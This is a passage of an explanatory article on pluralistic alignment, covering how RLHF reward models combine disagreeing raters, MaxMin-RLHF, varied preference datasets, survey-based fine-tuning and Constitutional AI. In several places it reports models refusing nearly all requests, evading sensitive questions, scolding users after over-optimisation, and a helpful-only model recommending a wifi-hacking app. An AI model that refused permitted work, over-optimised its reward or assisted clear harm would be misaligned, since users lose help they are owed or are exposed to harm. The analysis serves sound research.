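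GPT-5 was an exception to this pattern, refusing sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones. It also had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions of any model tested. Alignment therefore doesn't always lead to high refusal rates, but outsiders can't tell which part of GPT-5's training made the difference without access to its earlier checkpoints.

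## One reward model for groups that disagree

A developer could balance the SFT data and still get a skewed model, because the reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone. When groups of raters disagree, fitting that score means deciding between them. Critics have therefore turned to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They have found that ordinary RLHF behaves much like a known voting rule, and some have built methods that follow a different one.

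### How a 66 percent preference becomes 99.9 percent

Suppose two groups of raters compare answers A and B to the same prompt. The larger group, with 70 percent of the raters, chooses A nine times in ten. The other 30 percent choose B nine times in ten. The pooled preference for A is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives a reward gap of ln(0.66 / 0.34), which is also about 0.66. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of A by exp(0.66 / β). With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the odds become about 760 to 1, so the model gives A 99.9 percent of the time.

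The result depends on β and on the starting model. The table shows how often the best policy gives A.

| β | Even start | Start that gives B nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 13% |
| 1 | 66% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 98.8% |

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, any β below 1 exaggerates the pooled preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without the KL penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes how a starting model that strongly favours one answer can nearly eliminate a minority's answer even when β is not low. If the starting model gives A 99 percent of the time, then at β = 1 the best policy gives B only 0.5 percent of the time, although a third of the raters' choices favour it.

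A model that gives A almost every time matches a random rater's choice 66 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent if it gave A in 66 percent of its answers. But members of the smaller group then get the answer they would have chosen only about one time in ten.

The calculation applies only when raters compare answers on which the groups disagree. Such comparisons were uncommon in the public datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined.

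### The voting rule inside the reward model

Pooling favours the majority when there are only two answers, but with more, the winner can be an answer that the majority would reject. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model never receives, such as a rater's group. It proved that reward learning with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule.

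An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another candidate answer. On a ballot with three candidates, the equivalent is two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a reward model's scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts. At the best fit, the average win probability that the scores predict for each answer equals its average in the data, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so it also means a higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, so the result holds only approximately for real reward models.

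Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, which works out as follows for ten raters.

| Raters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

Answer a beats each of the others by six votes to four, but the reward model scores b highest because b gets 13 Borda points, while a gets 12 and c gets 5. The fitted reward for b is only about 0.15 higher than for a, yet with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy gives b 81 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and that critics think this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

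The example also shows two known weaknesses of the rule. Every rater places b and c next to each other, as they might if c were a clumsier paraphrase of b. Without c, answer a wins by six votes to four, so adding a near-copy of b changes the winner. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the six supporters of a claimed to prefer c to b, the points would be 12 for a, 7 for b and 11 for c, and their favourite would win.

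Developers can change the voting rule by changing how they process the votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. This produces the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head wins and would choose a. In the example with A and B, it would leave the minority worse off, because every label would then favour A. *Differential Voting* (2026) instead changes the training loss to get different voting rules. Nash learning from human feedback trains directly on the pairwise preferences, without first fitting a single score. It would also choose a, which corrects the Borda result, but it would not protect the minority, because it would choose A every time.

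None of these rules accounts for how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The poorer students lose far more than the others gain. Comparisons alone can't show this difference. Suppose half the raters gain 3 from an answer and half lose 1, or half gain 1 and half lose 3. The votes split evenly in both cases, but raters benefit on average only in the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

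### MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed the method in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which also presents what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model.

Chakraborty and colleagues compare the shared model with one tuned to a single group's rewards. The alignment gap is the reward, after the KL penalty, that the group loses by getting the shared model. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that this gap can't fall below a certain size for a group with distinctive preferences. The minimum rises as the group's preferences diverge from the others' and as its share of the raters falls.

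If two groups have different ideal models, no single model can be ideal for both. MaxMin-RLHF also trains only one model, so it has the same problem, and "impossibility" is a strong word for the theorem's result. The theorem supports the method only if the method divides the unavoidable loss more fairly between them.

To find the groups, the developer chooses how many there are and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the model under which that rater's choices are most probable, retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats. Suppose a rater chooses the A-type answer in eight of ten similar comparisons. That record is about 530,000 times more probable under a model that gives A a 90% chance in each comparison than under one that gives B a 90% chance. After a single comparison the ratio is only nine to one, so the method needs several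 choices from each rater.

The policy then maximises

(lowest average r_u(answer) of any group u) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and makes a PPO update in its favour. In the example with A and B, if each group's reward for its favourite answer is set at 0, its reward for the other answer is −ln 9, or about −2.2. Whenever the policy gives A more than half the time, the smaller group is worse off, and the next update makes A less likely. The policy settles at giving A half the time.

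The table compares this with two other policies. The last three columns show how often the model gives the answer a rater would have chosen.

| Policy | Gives A | Larger group | Smaller group | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF, β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| In proportion to group size | 70% | 66% | 34% | 56% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The proportional policy is a simple version of what *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls population-proportional alignment. Choosing between these policies is a moral decision, because each gain for the smaller group makes the larger group somewhat worse off.

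### What the experiments compared

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF by having GPT-2 write film reviews. In their simulated data, 80 percent of raters wanted positive reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. RLHF with one reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment shows that pooling preferences can neglect a minority even when satisfying it would barely affect the majority.

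They then trained Tülu 2 7B for pairs of groups with opposing preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. In one pair, the first group preferred answers a schoolchild could understand, and the second preferred answers only a PhD student could understand. With equal numbers of raters, a single reward model predicted the PhD group's choices with 70.4 percent accuracy. When the schoolchild group outnumbered the PhD group ten to one, that accuracy fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing.

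GPT-4 also compared the finished models with the original Tülu 2. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won by the first group's standard, then by the second's.

| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, raters 1:1 | One reward model, raters 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild / PhD student | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
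| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 points for the smaller group and did no worse for the larger one. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal numbers from each group, so the 1:1 model is the fairer comparison. Against that model, the second group's gains were 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so a gain of eight points is about four prompts.

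The model won 57.8 percent of comparisons by one standard and 55.6 percent by the other. If friendly and unfriendly were exact opposites, the second figure would have been 42.2 percent, so GPT-4 was probably rewarding some general quality under both standards. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about irreconcilable groups than its design suggests.

### Does a small group gain a veto?

Group size does not appear in the MaxMin rule. If the smaller group in the example had 1 percent of the raters instead of 30, the ideal policy would still give B half the time. A group with a more extreme preference could get its choice even more often. If this 1 percent chose B 99 times in 100, its score for A would be about −4.6, and the policy would have to give B 68 percent of the time to make the two groups equally well off.

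That last figure depends on setting each group's favourite answer at zero. Comparisons reveal only the gaps between a group's scores, so the zero point is a choice. If zero were halfway between the two answers, the policy would go back to an even split. The raters' choices can't show how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's, so anyone who uses the rule has to decide how to do that.

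Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) derive in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal model would give the most varied answers. This would ease the worry about extremists, since varied answers suggest an undecided group more than a fanatical one. But adding a constant to all of a group's scores can change which group is worst off without changing that group's ideal model, so the result can't hold for every choice of zero on each group's scale.

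A reward model for a very small group is inaccurate because it is trained on only a few people's choices. Mukherjee and colleagues found that under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority approached parity with the majority only when it made up about 20 percent of raters. Their method trains one layer of the reward model on everyone's data to capture shared tastes, and learns only a small set of weights for each group. In a film-review test where the minority was 1 percent of raters, the method raised the minority's score from 0.590 to 0.687. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808. On mathematics problems, the method did better than MaxMin-RLHF with minorities of up to 10 percent but worse at 15 and 20 percent. Both tests used formulas to simulate the raters, and the researchers gave the algorithm each rater's group.

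### Whether one compromise serves anyone

An even split between A and B gives each user the answer they like less half the time, even though it looks fair on average. Each group's average score under the split is about 1.1 points below its score for its favourite, so both groups would prefer a third answer, C, that they scored only 0.8 below their favourite. For a contested moral question, C might set out both views. Such an answer may not exist when people want opposite things, as the friendly and unfriendly groups do.

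The alternative is to give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes one method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which gives the policy the user's group as input and reduces the training loss of the group with the highest loss. This would suit the Pell Grant case, where the chatbot could mention the grant to students who need it. But the model has to know who the user is, and in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, matching user profiles increased inappropriate agreement.

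### Who defines the groups

Sorting raters by their choices avoids assuming that everyone of one nationality or age thinks alike. The developer still has to choose the number of groups, and Chakraborty and colleagues chose two, the same number they had used to build their data. Their algorithm sorted every rater correctly after four rounds, but real populations rarely divide into such clear groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging neglects minorities, but it acknowledges a similar limitation because it used controlled data and fixed clusters.

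*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each rater as a mixture of a few shared reward components instead of using fixed groups, then applies a voting rule that the developer can replace. A developer can also look for disagreement before deciding how to handle it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's preference data, using GPT-3.5 to relabel half of it so that the prompt no longer revealed whether the judge was looking for helpfulness or harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in predicted scores for helpfulness alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone, but only 53 percent when the two were mixed. This drop revealed the conflict without any labels showing which standard applied.

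These methods are still mostly research proposals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the links between the alternatives and social choice theory are still at the preprint stage. The methods also depend on whatever ratings the developer has collected, so the worst-off group in MaxMin-RLHF is only the worst-off among the raters. If none of the raters shares the views of Jordanian users, the algorithm has no ratings from which to learn a reward model for those users.

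## Collecting more varied preferences

Recruiting more kinds of people can add groups missing from the ratings, but raters can choose only between the answers a developer shows them. If a language model writes all the candidate answers and they express the same values, a new rater from Jordan cannot show a preference for different values. Researchers at Meta measured how common this problem is, found a simple way to produce more varied candidates, and used it to collect a large preference dataset called Community Alignment. Other researchers train models directly on people's answers to the World Values Survey. This brings the models closer to the people surveyed, but it can also lead them to give almost everyone the same answer.

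### What people chose and what models wrote

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips, and picked the best of four answers to each.

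One of the four answers was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three by hand from other Llama answers, so that two took opposite sides on some value and one was balanced. For 70 percent of the requests, that value came from one of the two scales on the chart of countries that Tao and colleagues used, which Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy and tolerance). On the first scale, a traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, and the second scale worked the same way. In every country, individuals' average scores centred near "balanced" but spread across all four combinations of values.

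The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more or less secular, or self-expressive, than the balanced one. On the hand-picked answers, it agreed with the researchers' labels 80 to 91 percent of the time. In English, the models' scores fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression sides of the two scales. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both scales. The models varied somewhat more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

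The 41 percent figure excludes every choice of Llama's default answer. People picked that answer 61 percent of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India, compared with the 25 percent expected from random picking. Including those choices shifts people's scores towards self-expression, but excluding them leaves few choices per person. A typical American saw about 14 requests on the two scales and would have picked the default on eight or nine of them, leaving about three choices per scale. Scores based on so few choices vary a lot by chance, whereas each model's score is an average over all the requests. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models do, although chance can't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

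Inglehart and Welzel's scales separate countries well on the World Values Survey, but in Zhang and colleagues' study they did not, and the differences were within countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the survey covers subjects such as God and abortion, while their requests were everyday and non-political. Their result is therefore evidence of a narrow range, and of skew against some people in every country, more than of skew against particular countries. Matching a model to the average Italian would still miss most of the variety among Italians.

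### Why more raters are not enough

Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One rater wants an answer that affirms the user's faith, and another wants secular comfort. If all four candidate answers are secular, both raters have to choose based on something else, such as tone, and the dataset doesn't record their disagreement.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why collecting more choices doesn't help. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is c + w·t, where c is how clear the answer is, t is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one, and w is how much the rater wants religion in it. The formula uses only the gap between two answers:

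r(a) − r(b) = c(a) − c(b) + w · (t(a) − t(b))

When both answers are secular, the last term is zero, so w does not affect the rater's choice. A rater with w = 3 and one with w = −3 make the same choices. Adding ten thousand more raters would not reveal the difference, and neither would training a separate reward model for each group.

Developers usually sample each candidate response independently, using a setting called temperature to make the choice of each token more random. This varies the wording of the responses more than the values they express. In one example, four GPT-4o answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. A user who would rather be pushed to get back to work can't express that preference by choosing among them.

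Averaged over the models, a set of four independent answers to a survey request included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time and a survival answer 30 percent of the time. If every request had the same chance of a traditional answer, about one answer in 25 would be traditional. A developer would then need to draw about 22 answers to have a 60 percent chance of getting a traditional one, far more than a rater can reasonably compare.

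The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They have a single model write all the candidates together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The instruction does not mention specific values, but it raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 percent and the share with a survival answer to 53 percent. For the procrastinator, one of GPT-4o's answers now suggested that the user might need a break, and another offered to talk through the task. A third proposed five minutes of work and warned that chatting could be another way to delay, and the fourth defended slowing down.

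The method takes little extra work because it needs only a different prompt, but the range of candidates still depends on the model. Two-fifths of the sets had no traditional answer, and if the model never includes a value in its answers, that value will be missing however many people rate them.

### How much better the models learned

Zhang and colleagues tested whether varied candidates make preferences easier to learn. They used PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values between 1,500 people and 21 models, taking 5,463 opening requests for training and 608 for testing. They made three versions of the data. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B wrote each candidate independently. The second kept PRISM's original answers from the 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote the candidates together.

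GPT-4o then rated answers, always preferring the one closer to a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained a separate model for each value and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with those of the model before training. The table shows how often the trained model won when the researchers applied SFT and then DPO to Llama 3.1 8B. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no change.

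| Value the rater preferred | One model, independent answers (%) | 21 models, independent answers (%) | One model, answers written together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |

Using 21 models instead of one helped with traditional and survival values, but much less than having one model write the candidates together. The researchers repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama and with other methods, including reinforcement learning. Candidates written together gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, model and method. They even helped models learn secular and self-expression values, which were already common in the independent answers, because a model needs contrasting answers to learn either side of a preference.

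GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the results. The researchers argue that its errors matter little because the test is whether a model can learn this judge's preferences from a given set of candidates. This defends the negative result well, since models failed to learn even from a judge that applied a single standard throughout. Human raters weigh many things at once and are less consistent, so the gains would probably be smaller with real people. The researchers consider the positive result weaker because they tested it only on these two scales. Each model also learned only one value, so the experiments don't show how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

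### The Community Alignment dataset

The finished dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, against 27,172 in PRISM and 169,352 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The new comparisons were collected in two rounds in 2025, and two-thirds are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Raters judged four responses at a time, all from Llama 3.3 70B. In the first turn of a conversation, the model wrote three responses together and the fourth was its default answer. In later turns, it wrote all four together. Raters were told to rely on their own opinions instead of guessing what the company wanted. They explained their choice for 44 percent of the comparisons.

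At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the requests, so researchers can see how much people disagree about a single request. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, which should help methods such as MaxMin-RLHF that group raters by their choices.

The raters are still not representative of their countries. All of them needed some English, because the instructions were in English. In India, 69 percent were men and 74 percent were under 35, and half of the French raters had at least some graduate education. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The researchers also selected 2,215 raters whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match their country's population, but they could not balance education. None of the five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia, so developers can't use the dataset to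 learn what Jordanian or Nigerian users prefer.

It is also too early to say how much the dataset improves a chatbot. The training experiments used PRISM's requests and GPT-4o's choices, and the researchers leave testing models trained on Community Alignment to future work.

### Training on survey answers

Survey data partly avoid the problem of missing candidates, because the survey's designers write the answer options. The World Values Survey also covers many countries that preference datasets leave out. But developers often discard much of the variety in survey answers before training. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes reducing a group's responses to their mean, median or most common answer. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik on each group's most common answer, so if 55 percent of a group said yes and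 45 percent said no, the training data would contain only the yes.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, kept individual people's answers and still found a large loss of variety. They fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan and China. The 31 questions covered subjects such as trust in foreigners, religious services and elections. Each question had three wordings, giving 24,324 training examples. A second training set of 20,643 examples left out the United States and Australia, to test whether those countries were pulling the models towards mainstream Western answers.

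The test used answers from 80 people per country. These appear to be different people answering the same 31 questions, so the test can't measure whether a model learned anything about a culture beyond those questions. Each prompt described a person by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and the model had to answer as that person.

The researchers measured the similarity of two answers on an ordered scale as

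1 − (distance between the answers) / (number of options − 1)

On a four-point scale, neighbouring answers have a similarity of two-thirds. For unordered options, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's, multiplied by 100. Diversity is 100 minus the average similarity, also multiplied by 100, between the model's answers for people from different countries. Real people's answers have a diversity of 37.9.

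Fine-tuning improved alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but the models' answers became much less diverse. The table also shows how many different options each model used per question before and after training on all 14 countries, compared with 3.61 for real people.

| Model | Diversity before | After training on all countries | After training without US and Australia | Options used before | Options used after |
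|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 2.64 | 1.19 |

After fine-tuning, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave nearly everyone the same answer to most questions, whatever their country. Leaving out answers from the United States and Australia did not prevent this, so those answers were not the cause.

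### How a closer match can be a flatter one

Suppose 60 percent of people in one country and 55 percent in another answer yes to a question. A model that outputs yes in those proportions matches a randomly chosen person about 51 percent of the time, while a model that always outputs yes matches 57.5 percent of the time. The second model's alignment is six points higher, but its diversity is 0 instead of 49 because it reflects neither the disagreement within each country nor the difference between the two.

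A model's answers for two countries can also become identical while each moves closer to that country's average. Suppose the averages on a four-point scale are 2.4 and 2.8, and the model first answers 1 for one country and 4 for the other. If it then answers 3 for both, its distance from the averages falls from 1.4 and 1.2 points to 0.6 and 0.2. Most of the lost diversity didn't reflect a real difference between the countries. Zhang, Xu and Zhang acknowledge that higher diversity isn't always more realistic, since their score counts any difference between answers, whether or not real people differ in that way.

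Their testing method probably contributes to the flattening. They set the temperature to 0, so a model always gave its most probable answer. A model that puts 60 percent on yes for a person from one country and 55 percent for a person from another will answer yes for both, even if its probabilities match the two countries perfectly. The personal details in the prompt may not separate people much either. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Hu and Collier's finding that such traits explained less than 10 percent of the variation in most subjective tasks. So it is unfair to expect a model tested this way to reach the human score of 37.9. The fall from each model's starting point is better evidence of flattening, but comparing the probabilities with the survey results, as Ryan and colleagues did, would show how much variety the models still had.

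Some of the errors need another explanation. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of survey respondents chose "trust somewhat". Nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. The researchers suggest that this option scores well because it is close to other common answers. But on their own measure, an answer chosen by more than half of people always has the highest average similarity, so "trust somewhat" would have scored better.

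The researchers also warn that fine-tuning harms minorities, and point to the Nigerian groups that the models matched worst. Qwen2.5's alignment with one of these groups fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training on all countries. But three of the six models improved on these groups after the same training. All six did worse when the training data left out the United States and Australia, which is the opposite of what we would expect if Western answers were crowding out Nigerian ones.

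Zhang, Xu and Zhang propose that the flattening may occur because fine-tuning compresses cultural information into a small part of the network. They recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question. In most comparisons, less than 10 percent of the neurons that were among the most active before training were still among them afterwards. This shows that the network changed greatly, but the researchers do not claim that the change caused the flattening. They tested only SFT, so preference tuning might have a different effect.

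### Choices, survey answers and what neither study tested

Meta's researchers changed the answers that people choose between and kept the usual training methods. Training on survey answers replaces those choices with opinions that people gave for another purpose. That makes sense for a model meant to predict public opinion, but it may do less for an ordinary assistant. Someone who says in a survey that God is very important may still want a plain list of productivity tips. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that scales that separate countries on the World Values Survey did not separate them on everyday requests. A model that moves closer to Jordanian survey answers might therefore be no more useful to Jordanians, and *Aligned but Flattened* did not test this with users.

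Neither study checked whether training made models forget other abilities, such as reading, mathematics or translation, although both give reasons to do so. In some of Meta's reinforcement learning runs on independently drawn candidates, models began refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, and the researchers had to strengthen the KL penalty. One model trained with DPO started counting or repeating itself until the researchers adjusted the same setting. These failures were easy to see, but a comparison of values would not have revealed a smaller loss of ability. The survey study used imitation, which caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in most of the direct comparisons.

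Neither study also compared its method with a separate component that reviews the model's output. Meta's researchers did test putting ten examples of a rater's choices in the prompt, one of several ways to steer a model's values without training. With the more varied candidates, this gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama a win rate of 86.2 percent on self-expression values, close to DPO's 87.1 percent. On survival values, which the model's default answers expressed less often, the win rate was 53.0 percent with the examples and 85.2 percent with DPO.

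## A constitution written by the public

A developer can ask people directly how a model should behave, rather than collecting choices or survey answers, and then train the model on the rules they write. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already developed a way to train models on written rules, called Constitutional AI. In 2023 it worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to train a model on rules from about 1,000 Americans.

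### Self-criticism and revision

In ordinary RLHF, people judge which of two answers is less harmful. In Constitutional AI, a language model makes that judgment using a list of principles called a constitution. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* with 16 principles, which they admit they chose in an ad hoc way.

The researchers started with a model trained by RLHF on human preferences about helpfulness alone. It complied with harmful requests. For example, when a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then prompted the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking and mentioned possible legal trouble.

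The researchers repeated this cycle four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised the answer without first criticizing it. Bai and colleagues kept the criticisms because they may make the model's reasoning more transparent, though an inaccurate criticism may not explain why the answer changed.

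They then used SFT to train a pretrained model on the revised answers. They mixed in answers from the original RLHF model to keep the new one helpful.

### AI choices in place of human ones

The SFT model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received both answers and one randomly chosen principle, such as preferring what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They combined these 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning.

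Recording the feedback model's choices as probabilities keeps the rewards moderate. If the model prefers an answer with 80 percent probability, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of about 1.4. Recording the same choice as a certain win would widen the gap without limit. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent, and the policy learned to give extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited those probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which caps the gap at about 0.4.

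A good deal of human feedback remained. People wrote the principles, many of the harmful prompts, and the worked examples that guided the AI judge. They also made all the choices about helpfulness, including those used to train the original RLHF model. Those choices could still introduce a preference for flattery.

Bai and colleagues also trained models with ordinary RLHF, using human choices about both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers found the Constitutional AI models less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The RLHF models often evaded sensitive questions, while the Constitutional AI models almost always explained their objections.

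The test conditions favoured the new method, however. The RLHF models had learned from workers who were asked only to judge harm and probably rewarded evasion. In the final test, the researchers told workers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from the new instructions. Collecting new human choices under those instructions would have separated their effect from that of the method.

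AI feedback did not prevent over-optimisation either. After too much training, models scolded users or included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most answers to harmful prompts.

### How Americans' votes became principles

Bai and colleagues wrote that a wider group of people should develop future principles, and that developers should adapt them to where people use the model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried the first idea in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the recruitment firm's tools didn't allow it. They left out people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

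Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and rules that training on principles couldn't implement, such as a duty to report illegal activity. That left 275 statements, and a typical participant had voted on about an eighth of them.

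Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one with about two-thirds of the people and the other with a third. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

P(agree | larger group) × P(agree | smaller group)

If 86 percent of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. A statement that 98 percent of the larger group and 64 percent of the smaller one agree with also has 86 percent support overall, but it scores only 0.63. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would pass.

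*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. The rule is demanding. Because neither probability can exceed 1, every accepted statement needed the support of at least 72 percent of each group. But a minority too small to form its own group gets little protection. If everyone accepted a statement except one participant in 20, and all those who rejected it were in the smaller group, it would still score about 0.86.

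The rule also excludes contested statements. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither passed, so the constitution gives no direct guidance on this question, which divides people within countries and probably between them.

After merging similar statements, the researchers reworded each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58, and they share about half of their ideas. The public one puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also includes some odd principles, such as choosing the answer with "the least jealousy towards humans".

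The public constitution came from a fair vote in one country, and it covers other cultures less than Anthropic's own constitution does. Anthropic's has four principles about not harming or offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public constitution has none, although one of the researchers' starting statements called for respect for non-Western perspectives. Huang and colleagues don't explain the omission. The public constitution does include acceptance of people of every race and religion.

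### Two models with different principles

The researchers trained one model on each constitution, using the same pretraining, human helpfulness data, training prompts, settings and random seeds for both. This is a much cleaner comparison than most studies of cultural skew can make.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
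| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models did equally well on knowledge and mathematics, so training on the public's principles did not reduce these abilities more than training on Anthropic's did. Huang and colleagues did not compare either model with an earlier checkpoint, so these scores can't show whether the training caused any forgetting.

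Elo scores come from raters' choices between two models' answers. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons, and this difference was barely statistically significant. It is also unclear which constitution did better, because the paper's table labels the measure "harmfulness" while its text refers to harmlessness. If the text is right, Anthropic's constitution did slightly better.

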